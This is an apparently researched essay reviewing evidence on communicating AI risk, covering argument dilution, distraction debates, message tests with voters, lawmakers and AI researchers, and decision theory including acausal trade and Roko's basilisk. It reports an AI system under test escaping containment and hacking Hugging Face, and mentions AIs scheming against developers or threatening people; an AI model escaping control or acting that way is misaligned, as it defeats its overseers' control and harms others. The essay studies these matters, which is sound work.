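Campaign staff usually compare drafts, but the public sees only the final version. An extra argument could therefore look like an improvement to all the staff and still make the leaflet less persuasive.

### Evidence that more is better

Sivanathan and Kakkar found that serious side effects in drug advertisements seem less alarming when the advertisement also lists minor ones. Sivanathan later overgeneralized this result in a TED talk, which Temple Law School quotes: "By increasing the number of arguments, you do not strengthen your case". The check-up experiment contradicts that claim, as does Petty and Cacioppo's finding that nine strong arguments work better than three. The original result still matters to anyone warning about AI, since a list that includes both human extinction and badly written homework might make extinction seem less serious.

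Recent studies of conversations with AI provide some of the strongest evidence for saying more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) randomly varied the instructions given to chatbots and found that instructions that produced more factual claims also tended to produce more persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes the number of claims as a predictor of persuasion and found the same pattern. Its unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, against about 12 for a restricted version. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion.

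That 89% describes group averages, which tend to fit a pattern much more closely than individuals do. A speaker in a conversation can also choose claims that answer the other person's doubts, which isn't possible in a leaflet. But the result does suggest that campaigners shouldn't cut good evidence just to be brief. It is much weaker support for talking about acausal trade, which offers very few facts that a listener could check.

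A weak argument can even be useful among supporters. The British Psychological Society describes research by Omair Akhtar and colleagues in which weak arguments for a cause made some supporters more willing to speak up, perhaps because they felt they could do better. Willingness to speak up is different from agreement, so this finding doesn't contradict the prediction that weak arguments make sympathisers agree less.

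Meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier ones) have compared many ways of wording a message and found small average differences, typically a correlation of about 0.1. The version that works better on average often does worse in a particular case. Adding a somewhat weaker second argument will therefore probably make a small difference, and whether it helps or hurts will depend on the argument and the audience.

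### Whether one worry crowds out another

The best-known complaint about competition for attention is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the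 *New York Times* so that they would all read alike. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, in February 2024, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. In June the rise was 0.12 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

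One result did suggest that extinction headlines distract people from present harms. In May 2024, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of significance after correction. The June experiment, with 4,800 people, found a rise of 0.11. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely, at least from a few headlines.

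People thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, regardless of what they read. They expected both to have about the same impact if they happened.

The experiments measured opinions, and people can rate two problems as serious without choosing between them. A newspaper editor with one front page or a legislator with time for one bill has to choose. In a University of Zurich release, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the distraction claim as false, but five headlines are not enough evidence to show that.

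Scott Alexander's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* responds to people who defended the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that we should worry less about superintelligence and more about unemployment. Alexander points out that nobody tells campaigners to stop worrying about police brutality because police also fake evidence. Concern about one kind of police abuse tends to increase concern about the other, so economists would call the two complements. People also don't complain that worrying about nuclear war distracts from a civil war in Ethiopia, and that comparison is much closer to the one between extinction and present harms.

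Alexander accepted that concern about one problem could reduce concern about another, but found it suspicious that near-term and long-term AI risk should be almost the only such pair. He also thought the two probably don't compete for money, as researching cures and providing support might at a charity for disabled people. People such as Elon Musk and organisations such as the Long-Term Future Fund pay for long-term AI research, and if they stopped, they would probably spend the money on preventing pandemics or something else entirely, not on helping the unemployed.

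The argument about money is convincing. The argument about attention is weaker, because people's reluctance to say that one good cause crowds out another may just be politeness. A reporter did ask Bill McKibben such a question about AI and climate change. Front pages have limited space, though their subjects are not fixed in advance. Many more reporters covered Ukraine after Russia's invasion in 2022 than before it, and their stories presumably took space from unrelated subjects.

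Others in the field have suggested, less charitably, that the competition is over status. The people who warn about police incompetence are usually the same people who warn about corruption, so attention to either problem helps both causes. But the best-known people who warn about extinction, such as Yudkowsky, and the best-known critics of present-day AI, such as the researcher Timnit Gebru, are often opponents. If a government acts on Yudkowsky's warning, he looks right, and people may take his other opinions more seriously, at Gebru's expense. On this account, calling an issue a "distraction" is partly an objection to who gets public attention.

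A critic of that explanation said it makes the sceptics sound more tribal than they are. If newspapers were suddenly full of fears that demons had possessed the police, interviewers might keep asking a police reformer about demons, and the reformer could reasonably call them a distraction from corruption. This could happen without anyone fighting over status, because time spent on a problem that doesn't exist is wasted.

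The same comparison applies to a campaigner who accepts the simple case but not acausal trade, and whose interviewer keeps asking about acausal trade. The campaigner can briefly say that the danger from AI doesn't depend on it and return to the subject, but the audience may already have connected that danger with acausal trade.

### From the argument to the person who makes it

In laboratory studies, dilution occurs within a single message whose arguments all support the same conclusion. The usual worry about acausal trade is that people will come across it in a separate essay that isn't about whether AI is dangerous. That removes one likely cause of dilution. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues that irrelevant information influences people partly because they assume speakers mention only what is relevant. A reader who finds an essay through a search engine has no reason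 to think its author meant it as part of a two-minute pitch for AI risk.

The reader might still form an average opinion of the author. Suppose they start with a neutral score of 0, which counts towards the average, then score each sensible article at 8 and the essay on acausal trade at −4. After one sensible article, the essay lowers the author's average from 4 to 1.3. After nine, it lowers the average only from 7.2 to 6.2. The numbers are invented, but they show why the stranger who has heard one short pitch is the hardest case. If readers do average, a large body of sensible work protects an author who writes something odd. This differs from the idea of weirdness points, in which each strange claim uses up part of an allowance.

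*“Top 10” reasons* describes how one bad argument might discredit a speaker. A listener who hears it may conclude that "that guy doesn't know what he is talking about" and start to doubt everything else he says. Weaver and colleagues offered this as a possible explanation for the results of earlier experiments but didn't test it.

Friedrich and Smith's results are some evidence against the idea that a weak argument makes the speaker look foolish, because people who heard a weak argument first didn't think less of the strong arguments that followed. This is the most reassuring evidence here for someone who publishes speculative essays, though a poor argument about exams may cast less doubt on a person's judgement than a belief in deals with hypothetical machines. Peters and Rothbart's account of dilution suggests the opposite. If details matter because they make someone seem less typical of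 a group, an essay on acausal trade could make its author seem less like an expert, even to a reader who finds nothing wrong with it.

Arguing at length can also change how people see a speaker. Catapano and colleagues showed 369 people a social media post that gave either three or nine reasons to like a brand of coffee. Nine reasons made the writer seem more expert but also more biased. The two effects largely cancelled out, so people liked the coffee slightly more but were no more interested in trying it. In an experiment with restaurant reviews, most people expected one review per customer, and even a second made the reviewer seem more biased. An organisation that publishes hundreds of essays on AI risk may likewise seem both well informed and obsessed to a newcomer, although people presumably expect more writing from a research institute than from a restaurant customer.

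How much this affects the simple case depends on who is listening. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, gave undergraduates strong or weak arguments from a more or less expert source. Students whom the issue affected relied mainly on the strength of the arguments, while the others relied mainly on the expertise of the source. Together with Chaiken's result on likable speakers, this suggests that a bad reputation does the most harm among people who aren't paying much attention. However, neither experiment tested a speaker with a strange belief, and such a speaker can still seem expert or likable.

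Attentive people may also have to rely on the speaker when a subject is difficult. A student can judge for herself whether an exam would improve her university's rating, but few people can judge whether training could give an AI goals that nobody intended.

The least attentive people are also the least likely to read a long essay on decision theory. If they hear of it at all, it will probably be through a headline or a joke, from which they will learn that the author believes something odd but not why. An opponent's one-line summary is probably more damaging with that audience than the essay itself.

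## What tests on the public, lawmakers and AI researchers have found

Experiments with university exams and swimming pools are only indirect evidence of how people will respond to warnings about AI. Since 2024, researchers and campaigners have tested those warnings directly. None of the tests below included an essay on acausal trade or machine consciousness alongside the simple case, so they can't measure spillover. They can show which versions of the simple case people accept and how much a few paragraphs change their minds.

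### How far a single argument moves people

In 2024, AI Impacts tested its list of arguments for existential risk on about 570 Americans in four polls, which it described as "small and scrappy" (*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*). Participants estimated how likely advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or leave it largely powerless. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

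In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from 24%. If the arguments had no effect and people changed their answers at random, a gap this large between the number raising and lowering their estimates would still appear roughly one time in 15. The answer format may have affected estimates more than the arguments did. People who chose from a row of buttons gave substantially lower estimates than those who used a slider or typed a number, perhaps because buttons marked "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem acceptable.

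One of the eleven arguments was a placebo, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production and gave no reason to expect extinction. People rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked third from last at raising their estimates of extinction risk. Surveys that only ask people how convincing they find a message may therefore not show whether it changes their beliefs. One participant even rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

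The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, did worst at raising estimates. A commenter plausibly suggested that it may have reassured many participants, because it mentioned 5% as an example of the chance experts give to extinction and they had started well above that. If so, the 2023 extinction statement might have done better, because it gives no number.

Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as events moving too fast to steer, raised estimates of AI risk most. Arguments about dangerous new agents, which are closer to the simple case, came next. But only about 45 people saw each argument, so the order could easily change in a second poll.

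In some of the polls, AI Impacts also listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw these, 21 lowered their estimate and 7 raised it, a split that would rarely happen by chance. However, AI Impacts ran the two versions in separate rounds and did not assign people to them at random, so the rounds may have differed in other ways. A commenter suggested adding a reply to each counterargument to see whether that cancelled the effect.

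In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Even after hearing the objections, 29 people raised their estimate of the risk, while 6 lowered it. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

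Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, but two people are too few to show that.

The audience was unusually receptive. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and they would include anyone who left because the talk didn't impress them. The study had no comparison group, and Soares helped write the paper.

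Noah Wilson got much higher figures in *Effective AI Outreach* with a different kind of question. 100 Americans, 20 of them Wilson's friends and family, each read one of four short texts and said whether it had changed their views. After an average of three minutes, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said they were more supportive of regulating AI.

These figures look better than they are because most of the answer options were for greater concern. Participants could say they were less concerned, unchanged, or slightly, moderately or much more concerned, which Wilson scored from −1 to 3. If people had answered at random, 60% would have reported more concern and the average score would have been 1, compared with the actual average of 1.5. Participants may also have wanted to please the researcher, and no group read an unrelated text for comparison.

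Among Wilson's texts, a story about people gradually losing control of AI scored 1.88 for concern, ahead of expert warnings (1.52), a comparison between humanity and an eight-year-old child (1.36) and an explanation of instrumental convergence (1.24). These differences would be useful if confirmed, but with 25 readers for each text, they were not statistically significant.

In AI Impacts' main poll, a fifth of people raised their estimates, and at Harvard a third did. In Wilson's study, four-fifths said their concern had risen. The materials and audiences differed, but part of the gap probably comes from Wilson's study asking people whether a text had changed their views instead of measuring those views before and after they read it.

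### Which messages people prefer

The advice to start with jobs and children is based on a survey that used a third method, MaxDiff, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling of a few messages. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues used it to test 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, so they saw a typical message three or four times. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

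Of the themes tested, jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

MaxDiff can reveal smaller differences than ratings, because many people will give every message 4 out of 5 if they aren't made to choose. But the results are only comparative. People must pick a worst message each time they pick a best one, so some messages have to score below average even if people like all of them. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12 readers in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 10. The extinction message could finish last in a strong field and still be worth using. A message that persuades nobody could also finish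 last, and researchers can't tell the two cases apart from the ranking alone.

MaxDiff also cannot show that talk of extinction harms a campaign about jobs. To test that, researchers would have to show some people the jobs message alone and others both messages, then compare how willing each group was to act.

Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could say on a theme. One mental health message, in which AI was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole theme. People picked the other two mental health messages as best about as often as worst. A badly worded message about extinction could have lowered that theme's result in the same way.

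Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result for existential risk to its distance from everyday life. But weapons of mass destruction are also remote for most people, and messages about them did better than messages about inequality and mental health. As with *The Day After*, the prospect of mass death alone doesn't seem to have put people off. AI-built weapons may be easier to picture than an AI takeover, or people may have had current wars in mind.

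The jobs message was the most compelling, but it may not lead to political action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain, so they might enrol in a course instead of writing to Congress.

People worry about different AI dangers to a similar extent, but when they have to choose between them, they pick the one closer to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues note that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships.

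### A real incident in place of a warning

In July 2026, an AI system that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, reports that Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill on AI security within days of OpenAI disclosing the incident.

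The research firm Engagious tested messages about AI in focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in late July and again in August. Participants used dials to register their reactions as they listened to a script. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

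For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says future dangers no longer sounded like scaremongering. The full script started with problems people already recognised, such as lost jobs and harm to children. It then described the incident, moved on to possible catastrophes and ended with specific laws.

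The incident may well have made the difference, because AI escaping human control, a premise of the simple case, was now something that had happened. But Engagious also rewrote the script to admit that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is "dehumanizing", which scored much better. The firm doesn't give the number of participants or any dial scores, so readers can't tell how large the effect was or how much each change contributed.

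Participants responded to the admission about science fiction by mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. That comparison, which campaigners usually fear, seems to have given people a familiar way to think about the danger without making them dismiss it. This fits the idea that an audience will tolerate a strange claim if the speaker acknowledges that it is strange, though Engagious didn't test the admission separately.

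Participants in the first round supported all six proposed laws whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The proposals included government safety tests, a way to switch AI off in a crisis and more local say over data centres. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but were more willing to accept specific measures. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

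### What people already believe

When pollsters asked Americans about the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. They then asked a new sample the same question and had people explain their answers. This time 31% disagreed. Of those, 36% said other problems were more important, 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it wasn't a threat yet. Another 9% thought people would keep AI under control, and only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

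If weirdness were the main obstacle, more people might have said so. The most common objection, that other problems matter more, may come partly from the statement's wording, which leads people to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war by listing them together. Many mentioned climate change, which the statement leaves out. Younger people were more likely than older ones to make this objection (43% against 28%). Someone could think other problems matter more and still favour strict rules for AI.

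People don't always know why they hold an opinion, however, and some may say "there are bigger problems" because it sounds more respectable than "this sounds silly". The objection that AI isn't a threat yet may also have become less common since the survey, now that AI agents are more capable and people have the Hugging Face incident as an example.

People can believe AI is dangerous without worrying about it much. Wilson cites a 2023 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in which 22% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, while 72% said they worried about AI little or not at all in daily life. The 2026 finding that few voters who expect extinction rank AI among their top issues therefore fits an older pattern.

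*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults. Nearly half (49%) considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24% thought it was that risky for them personally. About a quarter thought it would be very or extremely beneficial for society. Republicans (47%) and Democrats (49%) were almost equally likely to see a high risk, so concern about AI in general was not very partisan, even though YouGov found a growing gap between liberals and conservatives on extinction.

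Eom and colleagues also found that 42% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed. Someone who believes this has no reason to accept that AI could escape human control, however clearly a campaigner describes the consequences. The Hugging Face story may have worked better than a list of worried executives because it directly contradicts this belief.

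Americans who saw high risks in AI most often told Pew Research Center that their reason was the erosion of human skills and connections. None of the six themes that Trippenbach and colleagues tested quite covers this concern, although it resembles the "dehumanizing" message that did well in Engagious's testing. A different theme might have won if Trippenbach and colleagues had included it.

*Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a canvasser's account on LessWrong, reports that voters became more willing to discuss extinction over about six months. It suggests that campaigns for candidates friendly to AI safety should raise the subject more often. The canvasser says that less experienced volunteers had similar conversations. But these volunteers all already cared about AI safety, and people who answer the door to a friendly volunteer tend to be polite.

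### Lawmakers

Most evidence on lawmakers comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. It had no connections in Parliament when it began contacting British parliamentarians in late 2024 and asking them to sign a statement. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), ControlAI's Leticia García Martínez says that staff and MPs had warned the group that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, a third of the lawmakers she had met had signed.

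García Martínez prefers to show lawmakers the 2023 statement and its list of signatories, and one parliamentarian remarked on seeing Bill Gates among them. She advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because a lawmaker has no reason to believe that from a stranger. If a lawmaker suspects that company heads are exaggerating to attract investors, she mentions scientists such as Hinton and employees who gave up valuable shares to speak freely. She uses few technical terms, since a lawmaker who signs will have to explain the decision to others in their own words.

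Her briefings also revealed beliefs that can keep people from considering the argument. One parliamentarian thought a company's board would stop any dangerous project. Others assumed that an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. A campaigner who knows about these beliefs can answer them in a sentence.

By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and the rest to staff. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed, according to her *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Progress was slow until the first 40 or 50 signatures, then became easier as supporters began introducing their colleagues. Because many lawmakers were also following people they trusted, it is hard to credit the message alone for the later successes. García Martínez also notes that visible harms such as sexual deepfakes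 were making Parliament more interested in AI over the same period.

People who sign the statement commit to less than its opening suggests. The first sentence is a report that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for action on extinction risk, which is true whether or not the signers agree with them. Signers do endorse the claim that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. ControlAI itself now wants superintelligence prohibited. Some signers have called for a prohibition in debates and articles, but the number of signatures doesn't show how many would support one.

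*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a later assessment by lgonza and a colleague, counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Among lawmakers who attended a meeting and had not already supported the campaign, about 48.5% signed afterwards. The assessment also compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained the support of over 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. ControlAI gained signatures at about twice that rate, for a much less familiar cause.

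The two writers disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. The comparison also treats backing a particular bill as similar to supporting unspecified regulation, though backing a bill is a much harder commitment. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. The results show that mentioning extinction frankly doesn't prevent politicians from signing, but ControlAI gave them all much the same pitch, so we can't tell whether a different opening would have won more signatures.

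Researchers made such a comparison in a controlled experiment on American state legislators, though on a milder subject. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that they emailed about 7,300 legislators in late 2021 to invite them to a webinar on AI. They randomly assigned each legislator an email that told a story, offered expert information or only described the organisation behind the webinar. Compared with the plain description, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%.

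Because the emails were assigned at random, they almost certainly caused the increases. But they presented AI as a matter of ethics or technological competition, and the researchers measured clicks and webinar attendance, which take much less commitment than supporting a law. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT was released, when few legislators had strong opinions about AI.

Researchers could test the simple case on lawmakers in a similar way. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports an experiment on automated nuclear weapons systems with 117 British MPs recruited through YouGov. It also cites a 2022 review of 162 pairs of experiments, in which politicians and other elites generally responded as the public did. If that holds for AI, tests on the public are a reasonable guide to how lawmakers will react. However, other studies have found unusually large gaps between elites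 and the public on nuclear weapons, and extinction from AI may be more like nuclear war than an ordinary policy question.

Politicians have also reacted strongly to the Hugging Face incident. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about it and called the company's conduct "reckless", and Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence development, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Hawley is a Republican and Sanders caucuses with the Democrats, so the interest crosses party lines, as it did in Engagious' groups.

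### AI researchers

AI researchers can judge the technical premises themselves, so a good argument might influence them more than a famous name would. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and rated the statements again.

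One passage, by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, summarised the alignment problem. Another came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of very rapid AI progress in the near future. The third, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, warned about dangerous technologies in general. The fourth, an article from *Wired* about preventing misuse of AI, served as a baseline because it didn't mention existential risk.

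Readers found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing. But none of the passages had a statistically significant effect on their beliefs, and Field found only a slight tendency towards greater concern. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the study could have missed a moderate effect, though its results make a dramatic one unlikely.

Some of the objections were technical. Of two readers apparently responding to Aschenbrenner, one complained that the passage extrapolated "naively" from a graph, and the other compared its reasoning to predicting that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would think like a person. A scenario that makes the danger vivid for the public can therefore give specialists an easy reason to reject it. Field also cites earlier interviews with around 100 researchers, who preferred technical material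 by people in their own field to more philosophical writing. This gives some support for keeping philosophy out of material aimed at AI researchers, although these interviews also measured preference.

Many researchers did not know the theory behind the warnings. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew such concepts better were less likely to think people had exaggerated the risk. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest.

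Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. If so, explaining the difficult ideas would help, as Wei Dai hopes. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a safety fellowship, so they would be familiar with the concepts and concerned about the risk. The correlations are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated.

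Researchers may also be more sympathetic than their scepticism suggests. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, yet 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so some people must have agreed with both. They may accept the modest version of the simple case and object only to the confident one. However, only 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply.

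### Where the tests agree

Warnings from experts feature in several of these tests, with very different results:

| Test | How expert warnings did | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, public | Worst of 11 arguments | Change in the estimated chance of doom |
| Wilson, public | Second of four texts for concern, last for regulation | Change that people reported in themselves |
| Engagious, public | Fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives | Reactions to a script |
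| García Martínez, lawmakers | Part of a pitch that one in three supported | Public signatures |
| Field, AI researchers | Russell's passage was the most convincing, but beliefs barely moved | Ratings, and change in belief |

Some of the variation probably comes from differences between the experts. Engagious used only the heads of AI companies, whom many people distrust, while García Martínez can also point to independent scientists. Russell made an argument as well as lending his name. A list of eminent names also protects a politician from ridicule, which an anonymous survey participant doesn't need, so a lawmaker might sign because of the names without becoming any more worried.

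Belief, preference and willingness to act can therefore change separately. AI Impacts and the Harvard survey measured belief, and Trippenbach and colleagues measured which message people preferred when they imagined acting. Only the parliamentarians' signatures and the legislators' clicks record real actions. A campaign that wants votes or phone calls should give those two more weight, but the signatures have no comparison group and the clicks were not about extinction.

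Across the tests, concrete material tended to do at least as well as abstract argument. Wilson's story about losing control scored highest, the legislators responded to stories as well as to expert information, and an actual escape seemed to persuade people whom warnings had not. A concrete message can still be about a catastrophe such as loss of control, and doesn't have to be about unemployment instead.

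People also seem to accept rules for AI more readily than the argument that AI could cause extinction. Engagious found this in its first round, and Wilson's readers reported a larger change in their support for regulation than in their concern. A campaign for safety testing may therefore succeed among people who never accept the simple case, but a campaign to ban superintelligence probably can't, because people will want to know why they should give up something potentially valuable.

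## Decision theory and acausal trade in public view

Acausal trade is one of the strangest ideas in AI safety and has had some of the worst press. The simple case for AI risk doesn't need it, so it is a hard test for the view that specialists should publish such material freely. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and is easiest to introduce with a puzzle about two boxes.

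### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, according to The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*. An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the closed one. Before you arrive, a predictor that is right 99% of the time has predicted your choice. It has put the $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

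Suppose you treat your own choice as evidence of what the predictor guessed. Taking only the closed box then has an expected value of

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

and taking both has an expected value of

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

so you should take one box. The predictor doesn't even have to be good at its job. The same calculation favours one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

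Causal decision theorists reply that the million is either already in the box or it isn't, and nothing you do now can change that. If the chance that the closed box is full is q, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000 × q. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so they conclude that you should take both. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, trace the dispute to two different intuitions. Under evidential decision theory, you choose the act that gives you the best range of outcomes, while under causal decision theory you do the same but hold fixed whatever you can't control, which here includes the prediction. Both sides know that people who take one box usually leave with a million and people who take both usually leave with $1,000, but they disagree about whether this shows who chose rationally.

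Yudkowsky and Soares defend another view, functional decision theory. Roughly, you should choose as if you were deciding what your way of reasoning will produce wherever anyone runs or predicts it. The predictor had to work out how you reason, so you should be the kind of reasoner who takes one box. Academic philosophers have been slow to accept this. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report on the paper setting out the theory, recommended major revisions. The journal rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after an earlier round of review. The puzzle itself is respectable philosophy, and a campaigner can truthfully tell a reporter so.

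### From boxes to trade

The next case replaces the predictor with a second player. Two civilisations are too far apart ever to exchange a signal. One cares about animals and the other about paperclips. Each could make a little of what the other wants. If only one does, it loses 1 unit and the other gains 3. If both do, each gains 2. If neither does, neither gains anything.

A causal decision theorist would keep the unit, because a gift here can't cause a gift there. But suppose the two civilisations reason so similarly that they are bound to reach the same answer. Then either both give and end up with 2 each, or both keep and end up with 0 each, so giving is better. Giving on this basis is called acausal trade. If the other side matches your choice only with probability r, giving is worth 3r − 1 and keeping is worth 3(1 − r), so giving is still better when r is above two-thirds.

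Nobody knows how often distant agents would match each other that closely. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a LessWrong post, points out that two agents can accept the same theory and still model a problem differently or notice different evidence. It also argues that real cases resembling Newcomb's problem are rarer than enthusiasts think. Soares had given the example of a job candidate who does better by resolving to be bold, but the post says this resolution helps in the ordinary causal way, by changing how the candidate comes across. Computer programs that can read each other's code can also cooperate without any exotic theory, for example by cooperating if the other program's code is identical to their own.

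The same post gives a practical reason for specialists to study the subject. Two powerful AI systems might each commit to a tough demand before learning what the other wants, hoping the other will back down, and end up in a fight that neither wanted. Intelligence alone might not prevent this, since each could reasonably judge the gamble worth taking. This problem is much closer to arms control than to trading with distant civilisations, though it comes from the same literature.

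### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko used ideas from decision theory to argue that a sufficiently powerful AI would have an incentive to torture anyone who had imagined it but hadn't worked to bring it into existence. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry *Roko's basilisk*, the argument is named after the legendary creature that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument supposedly endangered people. Other users broadly rejected the argument, objecting that the AI would have no real reason to carry out its threat.

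Yudkowsky, who founded the site, wrote "Listen to me very closely, you idiot" in his reply, deleted the post, and banned the subject for several years. He later said that he had never thought the argument was correct, but was shocked that somebody who believed they had found an idea that could get its readers tortured had posted it on the internet. Outsiders assumed that he had banned the idea because he believed it. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* reports that Roko was frightened too and wrote that he regretted ever having learned about such things.

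Press coverage focused on the ban. In 2014 *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", according to Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk*. IFLScience advertised it as a banned thought experiment that people might regret reading about, and The Conversation used it to explain how Elon Musk had met the singer Grimes. Roko had meant the argument as a reason not to build the kind of AI that Yudkowsky then favoured, but several journalists presented it as a reason to help build one. The ban made it harder for LessWrong's users to correct them, because they couldn't discuss the argument on their own site.

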